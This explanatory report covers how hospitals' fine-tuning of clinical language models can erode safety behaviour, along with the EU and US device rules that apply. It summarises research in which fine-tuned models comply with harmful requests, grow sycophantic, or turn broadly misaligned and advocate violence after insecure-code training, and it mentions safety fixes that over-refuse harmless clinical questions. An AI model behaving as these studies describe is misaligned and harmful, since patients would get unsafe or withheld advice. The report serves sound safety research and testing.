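# Regulating behaviour changes from customer fine-tuning of clinical language models

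## Customer fine-tuning and the rules for medical devices

In customer fine-tuning, an organisation that has bought or downloaded an artificial intelligence (AI) model trains it further on its own data. In health care the model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in and produces text, and the customer is a hospital or a company that sells software to hospitals. A hospital might train a model on its old letters so that new ones follow the house style, or on past replies to patients so that new replies give the right clinics and phone numbers.

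Medical device law is designed for finished products. The manufacturer, which is legally responsible for a device's design, testing and monitoring, tests one version, and an outside reviewer authorises that version for sale. If a hospital then trains the model further, it creates a version that neither of them has examined. The new version may do its intended job better, but it may also have undergone alignment degradation, the loss of safety behaviour that the original tests confirmed, such as telling a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care.

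The law controls software that changes after authorisation in three ways. It sets tests for which changes need a new outside review, lets a reviewer approve a list of future changes in advance, and requires the manufacturer to collect safety evidence once the product is in use. All three put most of the work on the manufacturer, which normally makes the changes or at least knows about them. But a customer can fine-tune a model without the manufacturer's involvement or knowledge.

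### How fine-tuning works

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a long series of arithmetic steps whose results depend on its weights, the numbers set during training. A model with 8 billion parameters has about 8 billion weights.

In supervised fine-tuning, the commonest kind, the customer supplies pairs: an input, such as a patient's message, and the output it wants, such as the reply that a nurse sent. The training software works through the pairs in small batches. For each batch it

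1. runs the messages through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token of the nurses' replies;
2. adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities, which yields a score, the loss, that is high when the model found the replies unlikely;
3. shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A pass is one run through all the pairs. The loss measures only how closely the model's replies resemble the supplied ones. It has no term for safety, so it doesn't penalise the model for leaving out a warning if the nurse left it out too.

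Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. It needs a lot of memory because the software stores several extra numbers for each weight. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model of 8 billion parameters, while storing the model alone takes 16 gigabytes. Many customers therefore use adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to the original ones. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes the original weights. For a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, it trains two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the model then calculates with W + BA instead of W. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072, less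 than 1% as many.

The customer can keep the adapter as a separate file, and removing it restores the old model exactly. This makes a bad update easy to undo if someone notices it. Even a small adapter can change the model's behaviour substantially, because the adapter's product BA is part of the calculation for every message, including messages unlike anything in the training data.

Customers can fine-tune a model through a hosted service or on their own machines. With a hosted service, the customer uploads its examples to the model's developer or a cloud company, which runs the training and keeps the resulting weights on its own computers. The host can screen the examples, test the result and withdraw the service. With downloaded weights, the customer can train the model without anyone outside the organisation knowing. Hospitals may prefer this option because patient data stays on their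 own machines.

Customers can also adapt a model without training it, by using a prompt or document retrieval. A prompt is text that the software puts in front of each message, such as an instruction to reply in plain language and never to suggest a dose. With document retrieval, the software looks up relevant passages, for example in the hospital's discharge leaflets, and gives them to the model with the message. Both methods can change the answers a great deal, and a bad prompt can do harm, but neither changes the weights. A reviewer can read the prompt and the leaflets, compare them with last month's and delete them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which nobody can read in that way, so the only practical way to find out what it did is to test the model again.

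### What alignment means for a clinical model

In AI research, an aligned model is one that behaves as its developers and users intend. A test of medical knowledge would miss much of this behaviour in a clinical model. Suppose a patient writes to move an appointment and mentions in passing that one calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. A safe reply moves the appointment and also tells the patient to get the leg looked at today, because the symptoms fit a blood clot. Directing someone to more urgent care is called escalation. A clinical model should also stay in scope, so a scheduling and advice tool should decline to adjust a patient's insulin, and it should admit uncertainty when a message contains too little information.

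Staying in scope also matters legally, because regulators authorise a device for a stated intended use. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for its outside advisers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that the limits of that use can be hard to confirm when a model can take on new and varied tasks.

Developers produce most of these habits by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The habits are therefore stored in the same weights that a customer's training will change. There is no separate safety component that a hospital could leave untouched, unless the manufacturer has built one outside the model, such as a filter that searches messages for mentions of chest pain.

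### Four arrangements

The legal position depends heavily on who does the training and on what they start from. Four arrangements cover most cases:

- (a) The manufacturer tunes its own device for each site. The hospital supplies data, and the manufacturer trains, tests and installs a version for that hospital.
- (b) The customer tunes an authorised device. The hospital buys a product that has passed review and trains it further itself.
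- (c) The customer tunes a hosted general-purpose model, meaning a model offered without a stated medical purpose. The hospital uploads its examples to the host's service and puts the result to clinical use.
- (d) The customer tunes downloaded open weights. The hospital takes a model that anyone may download and trains it on its own machines. The developer may never learn that this hospital exists.

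In (a), a single company knows every version and has a legal duty to test each one. In (b), the new version can be compared with an authorised one, but the manufacturer may not have the hospital's data and the hospital may not have the manufacturer's tests. In (c) and (d), there may never have been an authorised version, and the first legal question is whether anyone has made a medical device at all.

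All four usually involve a further company, because most clinical products now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others adapt to many products. According to the FDA, these models are typically not made for any one product and are generally not intended as devices, and the companies that adapt them usually did not build them. So even in (b), the model's developer, the device's manufacturer and the hospital may each have trained the same weights in turn.

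### A fictional example

In this invented example, a manufacturer used another company's 8-billion-parameter model to build an assistant that answers patients' messages. It tested the assistant, obtained authorisation and sold it to 40 hospitals, each of which runs its own copy. One hospital finds the answers too long and too general, so it decides to train its copy on 100,000 replies its staff wrote, which makes this a case of arrangement (b).

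This hospital receives 2,000 messages a day, so the training set equals 50 days of traffic. A message and its reply average 500 tokens together, which makes about 50 million tokens, or 150 million over the hospital's three training passes. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights, that comes to 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take one modern data-centre processor roughly an afternoon, so neither cost nor equipment will prevent a hospital from fine-tuning.

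Of the 2,000 daily messages, 10% contain a warning sign, such as breathlessness or a fever after chemotherapy. That is 200 messages a day, or 73,000 a year. Each percentage-point fall in the escalation rate would mean that two more patients a day are not told they need urgent care. Hospital staff would not easily notice, because the replies would be shorter than before but still polite and mostly correct. If all 40 hospitals fine-tuned the model in this way, there would be 41 versions, and only one would have been reviewed.

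### Device law in outline

Both the United States and the European Union treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. They classify devices by risk, and the risk class determines how much outside review a product needs before sale.

US law puts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices have the lowest risk, and most need no application. For most class II devices, the manufacturer files a 510(k), an application showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. Class III devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence on the device itself. All of these applications are marketing submissions, and the FDA's own staff decide nearly all of them.

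The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to revise the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), sets out the MDR's four classes of device: I (low risk), IIa, IIb and III (high risk). For most class I devices, the manufacturer itself declares that the product complies. For higher classes, it must involve a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess devices, before it can put the CE marking on the product and sell it. In December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for the MDR. Their certificates are valid for at most five years.

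The message assistant would almost certainly need outside review in both systems, because its answers steer patients towards emergency care or away from it.

Both systems also require a quality management system, the written procedures by which a manufacturer controls design, checks changes, handles complaints and corrects faults. Since February 2026 the US rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard that European manufacturers generally follow. These procedures matter a great deal for software, because the reviewer looks closely at one version and the manufacturer's procedures govern the dozens of small updates that follow. Few hospitals have comparable procedures for designing devices, so a hospital that trains a model does so outside the procedures the reviewer relied on.

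The United States has no separate device rules for generative AI. In 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on the subject. It suggests grading risk on two axes and premarket testing loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. It also covers monitoring after release and the foundation models on which devices are built. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. For now, a fine-tuned language model falls under the same statute and change rules as any other device software.

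### Which European rules apply now

Two EU laws are relevant to the hospital's model: the MDR and the AI Act, a general law on AI that takes effect in stages. The AI Act dates come from two law firms, White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and CMS (2026), and reflect an amendment of July 2026. The MDR dates come from the European Commission. The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

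| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| MDR | 26 May 2021; the transition for older devices ends on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on class |
| AI Act: banned practices, staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act: most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
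| AI Act: high-risk systems in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Revised MDR | Not yet law |

The duties for AI in medical devices were due to apply on 2 August 2027, but manufacturers now have an extra year. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance.

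The AI Act's own test for changes after release, called substantial modification, is among the postponed high-risk rules. Until August 2028, the MDR is therefore the only EU law that determines when a medical device changed by customer fine-tuning needs a new review. Some lighter duties under the AI Act already apply. Hospitals and manufacturers must take steps to build their staff's understanding of AI, and patients must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, would have its full enforcement role from 2 August 2026.

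It is uncertain whether the high-risk duties, in their present form, will ever apply to devices. The AI Act lists product laws in two groups. For products in Section A, which includes medical devices, the Act applies alongside the product law, though the Commission may now lift individual duties where device law already gives equal protection. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and the product law is meant to add matching requirements later. The July amendment kept parallel duties for devices. According to MedTech Europe, the industry's association, the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on these duties during the talks, while the European Parliament wanted the AI requirements moved into the product laws.

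The same dispute now concerns the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR, which would move medical devices from Section A to Section B. *AI in Medicine*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, describes devices as remaining within the AI Act's scope. The law firm Hogan Lovells concludes that very few of the Act's provisions would still apply to them. The two readings are compatible, and the second is the better guide to what a manufacturer would have to do.

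Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position on the revision, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in the German trade journal Pharmazeutische Zeitung. The full Parliament is due to vote in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). Parliament and Council must then agree on one text, so the details may well change.

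Several of the European Commission's proposals would directly affect fine-tuned models. Notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes a manufacturer can make without telling them, changes it must report, and changes that need approval first. Where appropriate, they would agree a change plan with the manufacturer in advance. Hospitals would have more freedom to make and share their own devices. Periodic reviews would replace the five-year limit on certificates.

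Some software would also drop to a lower risk class, which could matter even if lawmakers leave devices in Section A. The AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk only if the device needs assessment by a notified body. Software that fell to class I would generally not need this assessment, so neither the high-risk rules nor the notified body's supervision would apply to it any longer.

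## How fine-tuning changes a clinical model's behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when every training example is harmless. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues first reported this in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), their models became less safe after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. Later researchers found the same effect in other model families and in models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. People can also deliberately remove safety behaviour with very little training data.

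Most of these experiments measure refusals by sending the model requests it should decline, such as how to poison someone without detection, and counting how often it complies. A hospital is likely to worry more about escalation, where the patient's message is innocent but the reply may leave out advice to seek urgent care. Developers train both behaviours into the same weights, so a loss of refusals is a good reason to check escalation too, though it doesn't show how much escalation has declined.

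### Forgetting earlier safety training

The hospital in the fictional example trains the model on 100,000 staff replies about appointments, prescriptions and test results. Hardly any show staff declining a dangerous request, because patients seldom make one. The data contain nothing unsafe, but they also contain very little that would preserve the model's earlier safety behaviour.

Each training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up. One could also write down a second loss, which is high when the model finds safe replies unlikely. Ordinary fine-tuning never calculates this safety loss, but each step changes it by roughly

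change in safety loss ≈ −η × (g_task · g_safe)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move, and g_task and g_safe are the gradients of the two losses. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, training on the hospital's replies makes the model slightly safer. If it is near zero, safety stays the same, and if it is negative, safety gets worse. A single step changes safety little, but three passes through 100,000 replies in batches of 32 take about 9,400 steps, and small declines in safety add up. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

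Safety training may be especially easy to undo because it is a small correction added after much more extensive training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes research on this "elasticity", in which further training moves a model back towards the behaviour it learned from the text it was first trained on.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows the effect with training data unrelated to safety. Two open models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, complied with more harmful requests after training on school maths problems, on sentences labelled as positive or negative, or on computer code. The average effect can be modest. Rim and colleagues, cited in Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), found that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in ordinary dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

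A clinician who read a sample of typical replies would probably notice nothing wrong, because the model has just been trained on similar messages and may answer them better than before. The lapses would occur in replies to unusual messages that the hospital's data didn't cover, such as a veiled question about how many tablets would be fatal.

### Safety in the first words, or in a few weights

Because each token depends on those before it, the probability of a full refusal is the probability that the reply opens like a refusal multiplied by the probability that it then continues as one. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* summarises research indicating that safety training often acts mainly on the first few tokens. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time when it should, and almost always completes a refusal it has started. If fine-tuning cuts the 98% to 40%, the refusal rate also falls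 to about 40%, even if the model continues each kind of opening exactly as before.

Training on a customer's house style can accidentally make a model less likely to refuse requests. If every staff reply begins by thanking the patient and moves straight to the answer, the model learns to begin that way too, and is unlikely to refuse after such an opening. A clinician would see friendly, fluent replies that do things the assistant used to decline, such as adjusting an insulin dose. This mechanism explains less about escalation, since a warning to seek care can come at the end of a reply as easily as at the start.

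Safety behaviour may also depend on a small share of the weights, so training could damage it without changing much else. Researchers disagree about this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* includes it among the known mechanisms, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites a 2025 case study by Ponkshe and colleagues titled *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct*. If they are right, a hospital can't protect safety by freezing a few safety weights and training the rest.

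### Copying the tone and omissions of local records

Copying the replies in the training records is the purpose of fine-tuning, unlike forgetting, which is a side effect. Copying causes harm when the records lack something the patient needed. For example, a nurse who reads about a swollen calf may phone the patient at once and then write only that the appointment is now on Thursday. The phone call isn't in the training data, so the model learns to answer a message about a swollen calf with only a change of appointment.

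Training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose the original assistant told patients to seek urgent care in 95% of its replies to messages with a warning sign, while staff did so in only 70% of their written replies, because they phoned the other 30% of patients. A model that fitted the staff's replies perfectly and sampled from its probabilities would do so 70% of the time. At 200 such messages a day, 50 more patients a day would miss this advice. The training run would still look successful because the loss had gone down.

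Those figures are invented, and the closest experiment is about tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used training replies rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions said to keep every fact and add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. Although the facts in the data stayed the same, the trained models became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. This is worrying for hospitals because a kinder tone is one of the most common reasons to fine-tune a patient-facing model.

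Patients might even prefer the new replies. A clinician would notice that something was missing only by comparing the reply with the message and asking what a careful colleague would have added.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

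Training on bad medical advice has a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, more so than training it on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a hospital is more likely to miss them in a quick check of the training data.

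The errors cause this effect, rather than further training alone. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same datasets produce no comparable misalignment, and that the effect appears with both full fine-tuning and rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible. Researchers still disagree about what changes inside the model, and Domingues and colleagues describe three explanations. Training may strengthen a "persona" that the model already had, a pattern of internal activity associated with bad characters in its original training text. The model may instead pick up on the intent that the bad examples imply, or the effect may come from the training process itself.

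The effect of training on insecure code varies by model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained two versions of each of 12 open models, one on 5,400 examples of secure code and the other on 5,400 examples of insecure code, then repeated the process with a second random seed. They asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The insecure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.06 points lower than the secure-code version in the first run and 4.42 points lower in the second. For Qwen3-235B, the gaps were 1.02 and 1.21. Only these two models showed the effect in both runs, and three others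 showed it in one.

In the same experiments, the researchers could stop training early enough to avoid emergent misalignment in five of the seven runs where it occurred, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Medical training data also produced emergent misalignment, and stopping early prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of those cases. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that bad conduct is harder to separate from the task when the training subject is closely related to that conduct, as medicine is.

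Diluting the bad examples also seems to help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on equal parts bad advice and ordinary chat. Those trained on bad medical advice showed negligible broad misalignment. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that dilution, or harmless training afterwards, can hide the problem from general tests and leave it intact on prompts that resemble the bad training data. This matters for a hospital's assistant because nearly every real prompt resembles the training data.

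Emergent misalignment is probably a smaller risk for an honest customer than forgetting or copying, because few hospitals would train on files full of wrong advice. The experiments used data in which all or half of the answers were bad. A hospital's data would contain fewer errors, such as an old batch of replies that gave a dose since withdrawn. A clinician would then see the old dose in new replies. Domingues and colleagues wouldn't count that as emergent misalignment, because the model is only repeating what it was taught, but the patient would still get the wrong dose.

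### Measurements on medical models

*MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) was the first safety test made for medicine. It contains 1,800 requests that break the American Medical Association's ethical principles, for example by asking how to conceal an error in a patient's record. The researchers scored answers from 1, a full refusal, to 5, full compliance. On the medical requests written with GPT-4, the average scores of medical models ranged from 1.90 to 2.98. Meditron-7b scored nearly two points higher on average than Llama-2-7b-chat, a general model with safety training. However, the medical models came from versions that had never had safety training, so the gap does not measure damage from fine-tuning.

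In *The Forgotten Shield*, Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared a medical model with the model it came from. Both are multimodal, meaning they take in images as well as text. Lingshu-7B, a medically trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had better medical performance than its parent but scored lower on both general and medical safety. The safety score is the share of harmful requests that the model did not satisfy. With plain-text requests, Lingshu-7B scored 0.475 on HarmBench, a general set of harmful requests, and 0.602 on MedSafetyBench. When the testers put the request into a picture as text, the scores fell to 0.238 and 0.347. A second medical model, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, scored 0.295 and 0.480 on the plain-text versions.

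The paper charts the parent model's scores without printing the values, so these figures show how unsafe the medical models were but not exactly how much less safe they were than the parent.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called MedHarm, which has 1,100 dangerous medical questions in plausible clinical language, on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal doses. An AI judge marked whether each answer was safe and whether it contained harmful detail that someone could act on. On a sample of 200, the judge agreed with human reviewers about safety 91% of the time.

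| Model | Further training | Unsafe answers | Usable harmful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | General conversation | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Medical | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Medical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| FuseChat-Qwen2.5-7B-SFT | General conversation | 26.9% | 23.9% |

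The models in the first four rows all start from the same weights. One medical training run raised the number of unsafe answers from about 18 to about 673, while another raised it to about 53. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how the developer trains the model, not only on the presence of medical data. They name one medical model, Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B, as an exception that fine-tuning made safer, because its rate of unsafe answers fell from 59.7% to 23.9%. However, it started from the raw version of Llama, which had no safety training, and its final rate is still far above the aligned version's 1.6%.

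Another large comparison found no overall harm. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 14 medical models and their general counterparts 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models obeyed fewer of the instructions than their counterparts did. On average, the medical models obeyed 3.4 percentage points fewer, a difference well within what chance would produce (p = 0.451).

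The UltraMedical models, one of which had the worst result in the table above, were safer than their counterparts in the robot test. The two findings may be compatible. Every Llama model in the robot test obeyed more than 60% of the harmful instructions, so further training had much less safety to destroy than in MedHarm, where the original model failed on only 1.6% of questions. The models also had to write action plans for a robot rather than the written advice tested in MedHarm. A manufacturer can't take a good result on one safety test as evidence about another.

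### Losses that refusal tests miss

Fine-tuning can make a model worse for patients even if the model still refuses every dangerous request. For example, the model can lose some of its long-context understanding, the ability to use information scattered through a long text. *Fine-tuning medical language models for enhanced long-contextual understanding and domain expertise* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with open-book exams in Chinese medicine. Each model was given the textbook passages along with the question and told to output only the letters of the correct options.

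The paper's cleanest experiment varied the mix of training data for one family of models, Qwen1.5. With nine general examples to each medical one, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.96%. With the proportions reversed, it scored 59.65%. The smallest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, fell further, from 39.02% to 33.73%. An even mix lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by about 2.5 points. These losses are moderate. The paper's more dramatic comparison, in which the medical model HuatuoGPT-II scored 4.73% and general models scored 37% or more, is between different base models. Much of HuatuoGPT-II's failure also came from discussing each option instead of giving only letters, as instructed.

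In a clinic, a model with the first kind of loss might overlook a blood thinner that the patient mentioned four messages earlier. With the second, it might write a paragraph where the record system expects one of three urgency codes, which would look like a software fault.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them are right. Fine-tuning on clinical records could make calibration worse. Staff often write with the test results in front of them, so their replies sound certain, and a model trained on those replies could copy the certainty without having the results. Zhao and colleagues list calibration among the properties they left for future work, and this effect is still a reasonable suspicion that has not been measured.

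The evidence on false premises is better. A patient might write that, since the bleeding has stopped, it must be fine to restart the blood thinner. A sycophantic reply accepts this assumption when it should question it. The warm-training experiment described above links this failure to tone. The test by Domingues and colleagues tracks eight behaviours separately, including sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts), because two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can fail in quite different ways. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, its results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, worsened by 19.5 percentage points.

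Harmless fine-tuning may also make a model worse at judging what information is appropriate to share in a given setting. For example, the model might include a patient's diagnosis in a message to an employer. Goel and colleagues report this effect in *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) cites.

### Putting safety back

Fine-tuning can add safety as well as remove it. Han and colleagues trained medical models on 900 of their harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a brief explanation. The models became less willing to comply with harmful requests, both medical ones they hadn't seen and general ones. More safety examples brought more improvement, and scores on four sets of medical questions held up. The result shows that safety and medical knowledge can coexist in one model, and that a few hundred well-chosen examples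 can improve safety. It doesn't show that clinical fine-tuning is harmless, because these models had no safety training to lose.

Zhao and colleagues repair the weights directly, without new medical safety data. Their method treats each model as a very long list of weights and works with differences between lists:

1. Make a copy of the base model with its safety behaviour removed. The safety vector is s = W_base − W_unsafe.
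2. Subtract the base model from the medically trained one to get the medical vector, m = W_medical − W_base.
3. Remove from s the part that points along m, so that adding safety should not shift the model's medical skills: s′ = s − (s · m / |m|²) m.
4. Scale both vectors to length 1 and build a new model, W_new = W_base + αs′ + βm.
5. Search for the best values of α and β. The software tries a batch of values, scores each resulting model on safety and medical accuracy, and concentrates the next batch around the better ones.

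With one pair of α and β values for the whole model, Lingshu-7B's HarmBench score rose from 0.475 to 0.905 and its MedSafetyBench score from 0.602 to 0.880, while its accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 63.5% to 62.2%. Using separate values for each layer raised the MedSafetyBench score to 0.989 but cut accuracy on questions about radiology images from 67.4% to 58.1%, a loss that could outweigh the safety gain in a radiology product. Searching for good values also matters, because random ones gave erratic results and much lower accuracy on some exams.

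The method needs direct access to the weights, so a customer of a hosted service could not apply it without the provider's help. Zhao and colleagues tried it only on models with 7 billion parameters. Their safety score also rewards refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani warn of this "over-defense", in which a safety fix leads a medical model to reject harmless clinical questions.

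Filters outside the model, which the customer's training doesn't change, have the same weakness. Li and colleagues found that one such filter, Llama-Guard-3-1B, caught 98.6% of the MedHarm questions but also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 harmless ones from medical exams. It also replaced thoughtful refusals with bare ones, which don't give a patient who hints at an overdose the crisis line they need. Adding the filter lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 96.2 to 1.3 on a scale for answers that are both safe and useful.

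Further training on harmless data at best partly corrects the misalignment caused by fine-tuning. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), it lowered the misalignment score of a model's reply from 95 to 55, but the reply was still judgmental and stereotyped.

### What decides the outcome

The training data probably matter most. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets of bad examples. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning need not cause broad harm. However, the good answers were aligned by design, and those in a hospital's archive may not be aligned.

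Some harmless examples do more damage to a model's safety than others. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes several ways to find the more damaging ones, including searching for outliers in the dataset and for examples whose gradients conflict with safety. It also reports that harmless speech recordings can weaken the safety of audio models, which is relevant to assistants that listen to consultations. The mix of training data matters too. General conversation helped Yang and colleagues' models keep their long-context skills, and safety examples helped Han and colleagues' models.

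The learning rate and the length of training, both of which the customer controls, also affect how much a model's behaviour changes. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Their open models learned the task first, and most of the damage came later. A hospital that keeps training for a last small gain in style may therefore make its model less safe, and if it checks only style, it will have no reason to stop.

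Using an adapter instead of full fine-tuning offers limited protection, because most of the losses in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments came from rank-32 LoRA adapters.

Base models differ widely in safety before customers fine-tune them. On MedHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of questions and Mistral-7B-Instruct to 38.9%. But good initial alignment doesn't make a model robust to fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at first tended to lose more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), although they caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

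The effects of fine-tuning also depend partly on chance. When fine-tuned on identical data with two random seeds, Llama-3.1-70B developed significant misalignment with only one of them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) therefore argues for several rounds of training and testing before anyone states how safe a fine-tuned model is.

### From small open models to large ones

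Most of the medical evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This is not a great limitation for a hospital that trains downloaded weights on its own machines, because it may well use a model of that size. The fictional message assistant has 8 billion parameters, the same as the Llama models in the table.

Larger models are not clearly safer to fine-tune. Nakao and Takemoto found that larger and newer open models obeyed fewer harmful instructions, but they measured the models as released. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, by contrast, emergent misalignment increased with model size (r = 0.67), and the two models that showed it consistently both had more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation was stronger with medical training data (r = 0.90). They also cite results from Chua and colleagues, who trained two models of one family on bad medical data. The version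 with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, and the version with 8 billion did so 0 to 9% of the time. A company that tests its training recipe on a small model to save money could therefore miss a problem that appears only in the large one.

For ordinary forgetting, there is less evidence on very large models, and outsiders can hardly collect any on the newest commercial ones. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 was the largest advanced model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service. Li and colleagues were already testing GPT-5.5 at about the same time, but only as OpenAI released it.

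## Testing whether a fine-tuned model has become less safe

A hospital that fine-tunes a model will check whether the new version does its task better, but the model can pass that check while becoming more dangerous. Suppose clinicians at the fictional hospital grade one day's 2,000 replies as acceptable or not. Before fine-tuning, 1,680 (84%) are acceptable, and afterwards 1,760 (88%) are. But 200 of the messages contain a warning sign, and the number of acceptable replies to those falls from 196 to 190. On the other 1,800 it rises from 1,484 to 1,570. The overall score improves because the model gives 86 more acceptable replies about appointments and prescriptions, even though six more patients aren't told that they need urgent care.

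An automated accuracy score could completely hide the loss of a safety behaviour. If software measured how closely the new replies matched what staff wrote, a reply that copied an omission in the staff's records would count as a good match. The hospital therefore needs a separate score for each safety behaviour, for both the fine-tuned model and the version it started from.

### What a before-and-after test needs

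The original model and the fine-tuned model must answer the same messages. This is easy with an adapter, but a hospital that does full fine-tuning has to keep a copy of the original weights.

Safety tests should use the same prompt, retrieved documents, filters and settings that will be in place when the model is used with patients. The FDA is considering a similar approach in its non-binding discussion paper of August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), this approach would evaluate the finished product as configured for real use, rather than the foundation model alone. By that standard, each fine-tuned copy needs its own test.

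The test messages must not appear in the training data, and enough of them must be dangerous. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find dangerous messages, since only 10% of the hospital's messages contain a warning sign. Clinicians would have to read about 5,000 messages, or two and a half days' traffic, to collect 500 that do. The test also needs harmless messages that resemble dangerous ones, such as one about a calf that is sore after a football match.

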